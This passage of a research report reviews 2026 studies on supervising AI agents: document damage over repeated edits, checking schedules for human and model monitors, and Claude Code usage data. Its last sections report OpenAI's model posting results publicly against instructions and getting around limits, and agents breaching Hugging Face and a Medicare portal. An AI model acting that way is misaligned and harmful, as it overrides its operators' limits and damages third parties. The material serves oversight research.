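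The right amount of human control varied greatly with the strength of the clustering. When the AI started in control, the policy gave the human control 0.9 percent of the time if each incident raised the rate of later incidents by half the standard amount, 46 percent at the standard amount, and 74 percent at one and a half times that amount. A supervisor who does not know how strongly errors cluster therefore cannot use this model to set a schedule. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 25 percent below the standard value to 25 percent above it reduced human time from 76 to 14 percent.

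The simulation also assumes that checking makes one incident less likely to cause another, and that the supervisor learns of every incident immediately, which leaves out the period when an incident is still undetected. Yan and colleagues expect that with detection delays, incidents could accumulate before anyone took over, which might make continuous supervision more valuable than responding to known incidents.

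### Damage from repeated edits

An agent's errors can also accumulate in its work even if each step starts without memory of the last. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark for document editing in 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and fiction. It has 310 work environments, each with a real document, 5 to 10 possible editing tasks and some related files that the tasks do not need.

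The researchers used edits that a second instruction could undo, so they could score long sequences of edits without writing a correct answer for each. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order in a new session. A perfect model would return the original ledger. The researchers ran ten such round trips in a row, or 20 interactions, each starting from the document the previous one produced. Nobody reviewed or corrected the document during the sequence.

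A program for each field then compared the result with the original. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and scores each part. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms does not affect the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers the score sharply.

The 19 language models tested on the benchmark lost an average of about half of the document's content by this measure after 20 interactions. The three strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, lost an average of 25 percent. The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the models. Its last column shows what the final score would have been if every round trip had preserved the same share as the first.

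| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | After 20 at a constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost equal after two interactions, but by the end Kimi K2.5 had preserved far more. A supervisor who tests an agent on only one or two edits can therefore badly misjudge how it will do on 20.

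All five models lost less than they would have at a constant rate, but they kept losing. Laban and colleagues extended the sequence to 100 interactions for four GPT models, and GPT 5.4 fell below 60. The first half of the extended sequence caused two to three times as much damage as the second.

### Rare but large losses

The average scores fell smoothly, but for individual documents, many round trips did almost no damage while a few lowered the score by 10 to 30 points or more. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure, and these failures account for about 80 percent of the total loss. After 20 interactions, 38 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents had at least one critical failure, compared with 50 percent of Claude 4.6 Opus's and 55 percent of GPT 5.4's.

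These results can test whether the failure rate is constant more directly than time horizons can, because they follow the same documents through successive edits. The table shows the chance per round trip, calculated from the published totals, that a document with no critical failure so far has its first one.

| Round trips | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude 4.6 Opus | GPT 5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 percent | 13.7 percent | 13.9 percent |
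| 2–3 | 5.4 percent | 8.0 percent | 9.9 percent |
| 4–5 | 6.3 percent | 9.6 percent | 9.3 percent |
| 6–7 | 5.1 percent | 5.2 percent | 5.1 percent |
| 8–10 | 2.2 percent | 2.1 percent | 4.7 percent |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the risk was nearly constant for the first seven round trips and then fell. For the other two models, it fell sooner. Documents that were easy to edit were more likely to survive to the later rounds, which helps explain the fall. Most environments also had fewer than ten editing tasks, so the later rounds often repeated an edit the model had already done on the same document without a critical failure. Each edit took place in a new session, so the models could not have improved with practice. A supervisor who keeps giving an agent new kinds of edits should not expect the same fall in risk.

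The table covers only first failures, so it does not show whether one critical failure makes another more likely. Either way, the damage lasts, because the next session works from the faulty document. Clearing the conversation helped in the running-total experiment, but it cannot remove an error from the document.

Risk also depended on the type of work. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved Python code almost perfectly, the clearest exception to the general result. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a field if it scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro met this standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. Edits that reorganize a whole document, such as splitting and merging files, were harder than local ones. GPT 5.4 scored 91 with documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 60 with documents of about 10,000. Removing the unneeded files raised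 its final score from 71.5 to 77.8.

Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and running code. The models' scores fell by 6 points on average, and GPT 5.4's fell by 3. The models still rewrote many files themselves instead of using code to make targeted changes. The researchers did not optimize this setup, so the result does not show that tools are generally harmful.

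### Whether a reviewer would notice

In METR's tests, a program scores each attempt, so most failures are visible as soon as the run ends. METR also has people review suspicious runs to find agents that passed by exploiting the scoring program. It found that agents succeeded substantially less often when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Automatic scoring can therefore miss faults that a careful reader would find.

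The errors in DELEGATE-52 are often harder to see. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest models mostly left it in place but changed it incorrectly. A supervisor who compares the lengths or section counts of two documents may notice a missing page but not a wrong quantity in an ingredient list. Such checks may therefore reveal a smaller share of errors as models improve.

General measures of similarity between texts were also poor substitutes for the specialized programs. Laban and colleagues tested several, including GPT 5.4 acting as a judge, and none explained more than 25 percent of the variation in the specialized programs' scores. A supervisor who relies on a general comparison, or asks another language model how similar two versions are, may therefore get little idea of how much damage there is. The 25 percent figure is not a detection probability, because the researchers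 did not test whether each method noticed each error.

She could instead use the benchmark's own method, which is to ask an agent to undo an edit and then compare the result with the original. If the two match, the edit probably preserved the information, but if they differ, she can't tell whether the error came from the edit or its reversal. The method also requires a reversible edit and a reliable way to compare documents. It would not detect cases where the agent misunderstood the instruction but correctly undid the edit it had made.

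Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* later described DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of work with little human review, not a measure of overall ability or of whether users get what they need. It reports losses of roughly 19 to 34 percent for strong models over 20 interactions, and less than 1 percent on average for Python. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialized tools. This is plausible, particularly for errors a program can recognize, but the note gives no scores for such systems.

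The newest model in the comparison, GPT 5.4 from March 2026, scored 71.5 after 20 interactions, while the version of GPT 4o from 16 months earlier scored 14.7. A supervisor therefore cannot assume that a later model will lose a quarter of a document, or that it will lose nothing. She can run the same kind of test on her own documents, with at least as many edits as she plans to leave unreviewed.

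## Trials of checking schedules for AI agents

Measurements of an agent's errors help a supervisor estimate how often to check, but they don't test whether her checks improve the result. In 2026, several research groups tested this by varying when an agent's work was checked. In one trial, people checked an agent either during a task or only at the end. In two others, a second language model did the checking, so the researchers could compare many schedules over hundreds of tasks. People might do worse on the same schedules because, unlike a language model, they get tired and bored.

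### How people find and correct an agent's error

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise commercial agents such as Manus and ChatGPT Agent. Each person supervised five tasks, including filling an online shopping cart, editing an image and cooking soup in the video game Overcooked. They checked every step of the first task but only the final result of the other four.

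Most of them dealt with errors in the same way, which Zhou and colleagues call confirm, diagnose, correct and redo. A person first compares the final screen with what she wanted. If something looks wrong, she goes through the agent's steps from the beginning until she finds the first wrong one. She then tells the agent how to correct it, and the agent repeats that step and everything after it. In one travel task, for example, the agent's list of actions showed 4 July as the selected date, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

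If a user checks only at the end, an early error forces the agent to repeat nearly the whole task. Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end, but one said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

### Calculating where to put the checks

Zhou and colleagues developed a method for choosing the checks that minimize the expected time to finish a task correctly. The method applies the trade-off behind the square-root rule to a task with a fixed number of steps, which may differ in reliability.

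Suppose the user knows that everything up to step i is right, and her next check comes after step j. Let V(i) be the expected remaining time from step i if she places all later checks in the best way. The expected remaining time with a check after step j is the sum of three terms:

- the time to confirm the result of step j
- the probability that steps i + 1 to j are all right, times V(j)
- for each step m from i + 1 to j, the probability that m is the first wrong step, times (the time to inspect steps i + 1 to m + the time to correct step m + the time to redo steps m to j + V(m − 1))

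V(i) is the lowest of these sums over the possible values of j. In the last term, the user goes back to step m − 1 because the agent may get the repeated steps wrong too. The remaining time is zero once she has confirmed the last step, so she can calculate V(i) from there backwards.

In Zhou and colleagues' example, an agent takes five steps, and its chances of getting them right are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The time to write a correction doesn't affect which schedule is best, because every error needs a correction under all of them.

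If the user knows the first four steps are right, she only has to check step 5. She has a 15 percent chance of finding it wrong, in which case inspecting and redoing it take two units and she is back where she started. So

V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4)), which gives V(4) = 1.3/0.85 = 1.53

If she knows only that the first three steps are right, she should let the agent do steps 4 and 5 before checking, because a single check after step 5 takes 2.39 units on average, while checking after each step takes 3.06. The table gives the result of repeating this calculation back to the start.

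| Last step known to be right | Best next check | Expected time from there |
|---|---|---|
| None | After step 2 | 7.51 |
| Step 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| Step 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| Step 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| Step 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |

If all goes well, she checks after steps 2 and 5. If the first check shows that step 2 was wrong, she next checks after step 3. This schedule takes 7.5 units on average, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. These figures exclude the agent's first run through the five steps, which takes the same time under every schedule.

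An early check is worthwhile here because the first two steps are the least reliable. In a simulated 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues found that the best schedule had a check after nearly every step if the agent got 70 percent of steps right, but only one at the end if it got 99 percent right. The square-root rule also leads to a single check in the 99 percent case. With the same times for checking and redoing, it gives an interval of about 12 steps, so a second check would take more time than it saved.

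### The trial with 48 people

To test the method, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent. Each person did a shopping task, an image-editing task and an Overcooked task twice, once with checks during the task and once with a check only at the end. The two versions of each task had an error at the same point but different content, such as office supplies in one shopping trip and fitness equipment in the other. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and schedules between participants.

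Checks during the task reduced the average completion time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or by 13.54 percent.

| Task | Steps | Assumed chance of getting a step right | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5 percent | 47.6 seconds (17 percent) |
| Image editing | 12 | 91 percent | 17.4 seconds (7 percent) |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93 percent | 49.0 seconds (16 percent) |

Participants spent more time confirming results but 17 percent less time diagnosing errors, and the agent spent 22 percent less time redoing steps. Completion time fell by about 29 percent for early errors and 2 percent for errors in the middle of the task, but rose by 4.5 percent for late ones. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants preferred checks during the task, 7 preferred a check at the end, and 2 had no preference.

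The researchers showed participants prepared screens instead of a real agent's work, and chose the errors, their positions and the waiting times in advance. This made the comparison between schedules fair, but it did not test whether anyone can estimate a real agent's chance of error at each step well enough to place the checks.

The 13.54 percent saving also comes only from runs that contained an error. At the assumed success rates, about a third of real runs would have no error, and extra checks would only slow them down. If the checks slowed these runs as much as they slowed runs with a late error, the average saving would be about 20 seconds instead of 36.

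The trial shows that some checks during a task can be better than none, but not that the calculated positions are better than evenly spaced ones, because no participant used an evenly spaced schedule. In a simulation by Zhou and colleagues, the calculated schedule was slightly faster than the best random schedule for all three tasks. However, the simulation used the same success rates and assumptions as the calculation, which gave the calculated schedule an advantage.

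### Errors that people miss

The calculation assumes that a check always reveals whether the work is right so far, and that diagnosis always finds the first wrong step. Both assumptions sometimes failed when Zhou and colleagues watched people supervise commercial agents. Participants failed to identify the agent's error in 5 of the 40 trials. In two, the agent had booked a hotel that was arguably unsuitable but not clearly wrong. In the other three, participants noticed that the Overcooked game had gone wrong but didn't find the first error, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

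*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find less obvious errors. Thirty-six people each completed six small Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic tests in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it passed the tests but broke one of the stated requirements. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent for as long as they liked before accepting the work.

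Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent. In 79 percent of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor's confidence after a check is therefore a poor guide to whether the work is right.

Success in detecting these defects varied from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why people missed them. If it did, a detection probability of 39 percent would halve the best interval between checks, according to the earlier formula.

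Because a check can miss errors, checking partway through a task also gives people a second chance to catch early ones. With a 39 percent chance of detection at each check, an error in the first two steps of Zhou and colleagues' example would have a 61 percent chance of surviving a single check at the end, but only a 37 percent chance of surviving independent checks after steps 2 and 5. The calculation counts only time, so it leaves out this benefit.

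Dissanayake and colleagues also found signs that people are more alert just after a failure. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 if a task with correct code came in between. This is weak evidence because the second group included only six people and some of the tasks differed. Still, it suggests that a supervisor's detection probability may depend on what she saw at her last check, which none of the formulas in this report allow for.

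### Checking a coding agent every few steps

*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared checking schedules on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of 300 issues from open-source Python projects. An agent resolves an issue if its changes make the failing tests pass without breaking others. At each check, a second language model, the monitor, read the agent's recent steps and gave it advice.

The agent, which used GPT-5-mini, first attempted every issue without a monitor. It resolved 145 and failed 155. It then attempted them again with GPT-5.2 checking its work every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps.

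| | Issues it had failed | Issues it had resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved with a check every 3 steps | 23.87 percent | At least 88.28 percent |
| Resolved with a check every 15 steps | 14.19 percent | At least 88.28 percent |
| Tokens per issue, every 3 steps | 0.70 million | 0.45 million |
| Tokens per issue, every 15 steps | 0.49 million | 0.30 million |

Frequent checks helped on issues the agent had earlier failed to resolve and made little difference on those it had resolved. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single interval suits every run. However, they could group the issues this way only because the agent had attempted them before, and a supervisor facing a new issue does not know which group it belongs to.

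The agent would probably have resolved some of the 155 issues by luck on a second attempt, even without advice. Comparing the checking intervals is more informative, because the agent had a second attempt at every interval. Checking every 3 steps instead of every 15 resolved 15 more of the 155 issues. It also used about 54 million more tokens over all 300 issues, or about 3.6 million for each additional issue resolved.

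A monitor can also wait for signs of trouble instead of checking at fixed intervals. LivePlan, a monitor that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, gives advice when the agent's actions match certain patterns, such as repeating the same action. In a test on the same benchmark, the agent failed 152 issues, and in 35 of them LivePlan never gave any advice. In those 35, the agent had changed the wrong part of the program, written faulty code or fixed only part of the problem, but its actions matched none of LivePlan's patterns.

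### Changing the interval during a run

Wang and colleagues designed Cadence to check more often when an agent is in trouble. At each check, the monitor examines the agent's next step before the agent carries it out. If the work is on track or has only minor faults, the agent carries out the step and receives advice, and the interval before the next check grows by two steps. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the monitor discards the step and tells the agent to try again, and the interval returns to its starting length.

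With the standard settings, the interval starts at 5 steps and cannot exceed 20. If nothing serious goes wrong, the checks come at steps 5, 12, 21 and 32. If the monitor discards step 21, the next checks come at steps 26 and 33. Checking more often after an error makes sense if errors cluster, as they did in the agent records that Yan and colleagues analysed.

The main trial used a different agent model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows its results with mini-swe-agent, a program that lets a model work through a command line.

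| Schedule | What the monitor can do | Issues resolved | Checks per issue | Tokens per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | | 17.0 percent | 0 | 1.42 million |
| Every 5 steps | Advise | 34.0 percent | 10.1 | 1.75 million |
| Adaptive | Advise | 35.0 percent | 6.8 | 1.11 million |
| Every 3 steps | Advise or discard a step | 45.7 percent | 12.5 | 1.18 million |
| Every 5 steps | Advise or discard a step | 42.0 percent | 8.0 | 1.20 million |
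| Every 7 steps | Advise or discard a step | 33.3 percent | 5.1 | 1.03 million |
| Adaptive (Cadence) | Advise or discard a step | 42.3 percent | 5.9 | 1.03 million |

Most of Cadence's advantage over ordinary checks every five steps came from letting the monitor discard a step. This raised the success rate by seven or eight percentage points under both the fixed and adaptive schedules, while adapting the interval raised it by one point at most. The main benefit of the adaptive schedule was efficiency, since it resolved about as many issues as checking every five steps, with 27 percent fewer checks and 15 percent fewer tokens. Checking every three steps resolved ten more issues than Cadence, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

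Checking every seven steps used about as many tokens as Cadence but resolved 27 fewer issues. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the timing of checks matters. Part of the difference may come from Cadence's earlier first check. When they started the adaptive interval at seven steps instead of five, the agent resolved only 36 percent of issues.

Better timing would not have prevented most of the remaining failures. Wang and colleagues examined 284 of them, from mini-swe-agent and a second coding agent, Moatless. In 23 cases, the agent finished before the first check. In 141, the monitor misdiagnosed the problem or gave poor advice, and in the other 120, the agent did not properly follow good advice.

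The benefit also depended on the agent. Cadence raised the success rate by 25 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash but by less than 5 for GPT-5-mini, which resolved 48 percent of issues without help and finished them in fewer steps. GPT-5.2 may have helped the weaker agent partly by working out solutions for it. The trial does not show how many issues GPT-5.2 could have resolved alone.

A person could not easily take the monitor's place on these schedules. With ordinary checks every three steps, the monitor made about 21 checks per issue. If a person needed two minutes for each, she would spend 42 minutes checking one bug fix, not counting the time lost by interrupting other work. We therefore can't infer from these results how often a person should check.

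### Choosing which actions to review

A supervisor can choose which actions to review by their type instead of by counting steps. Ordinary records are a poor guide to which types to review, because reviewers usually check the work that worries them. Runs with more reviews may therefore fail more often, even if every review helps.

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, avoided this problem by choosing at random which actions to review. Their agents handled simulated customers' orders in a benchmark called τ-bench Retail. Each time an agent proposed using a tool, for example to look up or cancel an order, there was a 50 percent chance that the language model GPT-6 Luna would review the proposed action. The reviewer could approve the action, replace it or ask the customer for more information. Because the reviews were random, the researchers could estimate the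 effect of reviewing each kind of action from the same 2,280 runs.

They then tested nine simple policies directly, running each 456 times with a GPT-5 nano agent. Each policy reviewed every action of one kind, such as looking up order details, and no others. All nine had a higher estimated success rate than no review. The estimates from the randomized runs were also positive for all nine, so one randomized trial may be enough to identify promising policies without testing each one separately.

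The effect of review varied by action and by agent. For an agent using Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing information lookups had almost no effect on average, but reviewing lookups of account details helped. In ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tasks on a simulated phone, reviewing one tool that converts dates and times raised GPT-5 nano's score by an estimated 6.9 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 12.6). Sawarni and colleagues compared 49 groups of actions in that benchmark, so two or three might look significant by chance, and they recommend retesting the most promising ones.

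There is less evidence about when people should step in. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) studied staff who took over customer-service chats from an AI agent at Alibaba. Earlier intervention appeared particularly valuable when customers were upset, likely because staff who joined before a customer became very angry thought they could still save the conversation and tried harder. The finding is an association between timing and service quality, and chats with early intervention may have differed in other ways.

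Stepping in early can also waste effort if the agent would have corrected its own mistake. Zhou and colleagues assume in their calculation that agents never correct themselves. *When to Intervene?* (2026) tests whether one can predict which errors an agent will recover from, but not whether acting on those predictions improves the result.

### Features that still need testing

These trials cover some features of a checking schedule, mostly with a language model as the checker.

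| Feature | Tested with people checking | Tested with a language model checking |
|---|---|---|
| Checks during a task instead of only at the end | Yes, with a simulated agent | No |
| Different fixed intervals | No | Yes |
| An interval that changes during a run | No | Yes |
| Reviewing only certain kinds of action | No | Yes |
| Delay before a correction arrives | No | No |
| Errors that no check can reveal at first | No | No |

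Participants in Zhou and colleagues' trial sat at the screen and could answer each check immediately. If the agent had to wait for answers, extra checks would soon stop saving time. With two extra checks per run, the average saving of 36 seconds would disappear if each answer took 18 seconds longer. In the five-step example, adding a wait of three time units to every check would make a single check at the end the best schedule. This agrees with the earlier result for machines that halt at each check.

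Wang and colleagues deliberately excluded delay from their trial. An earlier monitor, Wink, runs in the background while the agent keeps working, so its advice arrives an unpredictable number of steps later. Wang and colleagues paused the agent during each check so that differences in delay would not affect the comparison. Their trial therefore did not test how an adaptive schedule would perform if the agent had already built on an error by the time the advice arrived.

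None of the trials planted errors that became detectable only later. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were hard to notice, but anyone who examined the right code could have found them immediately.

Latent errors could be especially problematic for an adaptive schedule, because the interval between checks keeps growing while the monitor finds nothing wrong. Suppose an error in a 46-step run first becomes visible at step 33, and each check after that has a 25 percent chance of revealing it. If Cadence has found no serious problem so far, its only remaining check is at step 45, which gives it a 25 percent chance of catching the error. A monitor that checks every five steps would still have checks at steps 35, 40 and 45, and would catch the error 58 percent of the time.

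## How people supervise AI agents in use

Researchers decided when each check took place in the controlled trials, but in ordinary work people decide for themselves, often without much thought. They glance at the screen, wait for the agent to finish, or do something else. Usage data, interviews and incident reports from 2025 and 2026 show some of these habits and how long a few serious errors went unnoticed.

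### How long a coding agent works between prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in turns. A turn begins when the agent starts on a prompt and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or the user interrupts it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures these turns with a tool that analyses sessions without showing the conversations to staff.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over the months of the study. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It declined somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

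The rise before January was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users' growing trust and ambition contributed, and concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Data from its own staff offer some support. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the models and the staff's skill in using them may both have improved over those months, so the figures do not show that fewer interventions would have been safe with the same model.

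The length of a turn is an imperfect measure of the time between checks. A user may watch the screen throughout a ten-minute turn, or leave the result unread until the next morning. A faster model also shortens the turn without reducing the amount of work between checks.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures the amount of work directly, in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An action here is a step such as reading a file or running a command. The table's last column assumes a reading speed of 240 words a minute.

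| User's apparent expertise in the task | Actions per prompt | Words of output per prompt | Time to read the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | about 5 | about 600 | 2.5 minutes |
| All users, average | about 10 | 2,400 | 10 minutes |
| Expert | about 12 | 3,200 | 13 minutes |

A supervisor who read everything would therefore often spend longer reading than the agent spent working. Some prompts set off more than 100 actions.

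People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do (planning) but only 20 percent of those about how to do it (execution), a division that resembles supervisory control. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions, compared with eight when the user made more than 80 percent of the execution decisions.

### Approving less and interrupting more

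By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions.

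Anthropic attributes this to users changing how they supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Because the agent no longer waits for approval each time, experienced users give up the chance to stop an irreversible action before it happens.

Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. At ten actions per prompt, a user asked to approve only those would get about one request every 12 or 13 prompts. The 0.8 percent figure depends on Claude's own classification of the actions, and the share may be quite different in Claude Code.

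In the same data, people appeared to have some involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

The agent can also start a check itself by asking a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked questions more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Questions help when the agent recognizes that it is unsure, but an agent that confidently misunderstands an instruction has no reason to ask. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

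### Why usage records do not show whether people caught errors

An interruption rate depends on how often the agent errs and how often the user notices, so usage records can look the same for agents with different error rates. Suppose users interrupt 9 percent of turns, always because of an error. The agent may have erred in 10 percent of turns, with users catching 90 percent of the errors, or in 45 percent of turns, with users catching 20 percent.

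Many interruptions are also unrelated to errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 percent. In another 17 percent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users wanted to take the next step themselves. If the 32 percent also applies to experienced users, they supplied context or a correction in only about 3 percent of their turns.

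The comparison between new and experienced users has other weaknesses. People who found the agent unreliable may have quit before their 750th session, so those who remained would be more trusting even if nobody had changed their habits. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would give them more reasons to interrupt.

The later study comes closer to measuring results. Anthropic used a language model to judge whether each session succeeded and to look for firm evidence of success, such as passing tests. The rate of success verified this way was 15 percent for apparent novices and 28 to 33 percent for users with intermediate or higher expertise. Among sessions that ran into visible trouble, it was 4 percent for novices and 15 percent for experts. Knowledge of the subject seems to help people recover from problems they can see.

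A session could still count as a success if it contained an error nobody noticed, because the tests might pass and the user might be satisfied. Anthropic did not observe what happened to the work afterwards. It also left out non-interactive use, in which no user is present to answer the agent. In the complacency experiments with flight simulators, researchers could count missed malfunctions because they had planted them, but nobody knows how many errors Anthropic's sessions contained.

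### What developers say they do

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers about how they supervise coding agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Twelve of the developers used agents every day, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience.

The users rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unless something prompted them to. Those who did look mostly skimmed. To spot trouble, users relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with many turns. One developer had noticed that after half an hour to an hour, an agent began doing things nobody had asked for.

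Run time is an easy cue to follow because a timer can measure it. It also matches the 17 percent of interruptions in Anthropic's records that came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But it reveals only errors that slow the agent down, so it would miss an agent that quickly edits the wrong file.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers could do without live monitoring because they gave agents small tasks. If an agent finishes in a few minutes, its work can be checked soon even if nobody watches it run. To prevent errors, some developers also listed things the agent must never delete, and many worked out a plan with the agent before it wrote any code. Redirecting an agent that went wrong partway through was unreliable. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again, which fits the finding by Sinha and colleagues that a model's earlier mistakes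 can lead to more.

Most checking happened at the end. One developer read and approved every line of code, because colleagues needed to know exactly how it worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes. Many used shortcuts to save time when reviewing an agent's work. The table adds an example of an error each shortcut could miss.

| What developers relied on | An error it could miss |
|---|---|
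| The agent's plan, as a description of what it did | A step where the agent departed from the plan |
| Passing tests, as proof that the code is correct | A broken requirement that no test covers |
| A quick look at summaries, changed files or function names | A wrong number in a line that looks normal |
| The agent's judgment on an unfamiliar subject | An error that only a specialist would recognize |

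Some of these errors are easy to miss even in a more careful review, as the silent defects were in the trial by Dissanayake and colleagues.

One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more if they agreed. If each agent is wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1 percent of the time. But two models trained on similar material may misread an unclear instruction in the same way, and then their agreement is much weaker evidence that the result is right.

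Corrections also added to the time developers spent reviewing. After asking an agent to fix one error, developers felt they had to reread all the code, because the agent might have changed something else. If each review takes 20 minutes and the agent needs two rounds of fixes, the developer spends an hour reviewing. This gives developers a reason to check less thoroughly, especially late in the process.

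The sample was small, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer. They had generous computing budgets and mostly delegated small tasks, so their habits may not suit agents that run for days. They also described their behaviour from memory, and their accounts may be no more reliable than those of the pilots in Senders' research.

Their accounts nevertheless give some reason to doubt Anthropic's interpretation that the rising interruption rate is a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent. Even those users leave about 91 percent of turns uninterrupted, and their interruptions could come from an occasional glance.

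### When each action looks acceptable by itself

Approving every action is the most frequent check possible, but it can still fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model designed to work alone for very long periods, the model often kept trying after it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

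In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service. The benchmark's instructions said to post them publicly on GitHub, and after about an hour the model did so. OpenAI quickly removed the entry from consideration, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting submissions cited it.

OpenAI observes that safety controls for AI assistants often check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. In this model's work, each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

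Suppose a purchasing agent may place orders of up to $100, and it places 30 orders of $90 for the same project. A supervisor who judges each order separately approves all 30, although she would have refused a single request for $2,700. Checking more often would not help, because she already checks every order. She also has to check the total.

OpenAI paused access to the model after several such incidents. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions so far. If the monitor detects signs that the model is getting around a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

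Reading whole trajectories can take much more effort than reading single actions. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions and a monitor rereads everything from the beginning after every ten. It reads 50,500 actions in total, about 50 times as many as the agent took. A monitor could avoid most of the rereading by keeping a summary of earlier actions, but it might then miss a connection between a new action and a detail the summary left out.

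To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention. This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate, and the monitor and users may also have missed problems they couldn't recognize.

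A monitor can protect only the runs in which it is on. OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the day it found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it had deliberately left the new safeguards off for the evaluation of cyber capabilities during which the attack happened.

### How long incidents went unnoticed

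To compare incidents, we have to separate when an agent acted, when its developer found out, and when the developer told anyone else. The table gives these dates for incidents involving OpenAI's agents, with days since the event in brackets. For Hugging Face, the count starts on 11 July, when the most intense part of the attack began.

| Where the agents gained access | Occurred | OpenAI found out | OpenAI told those affected | Public disclosure |
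|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (9) | About 21 July (10) | 16 July by Hugging Face (5), 21 July by OpenAI (10) |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August (54) | 10 September (83) | 24 September (97) |
| The live internet, during a training run | September | Within 15 minutes | | |

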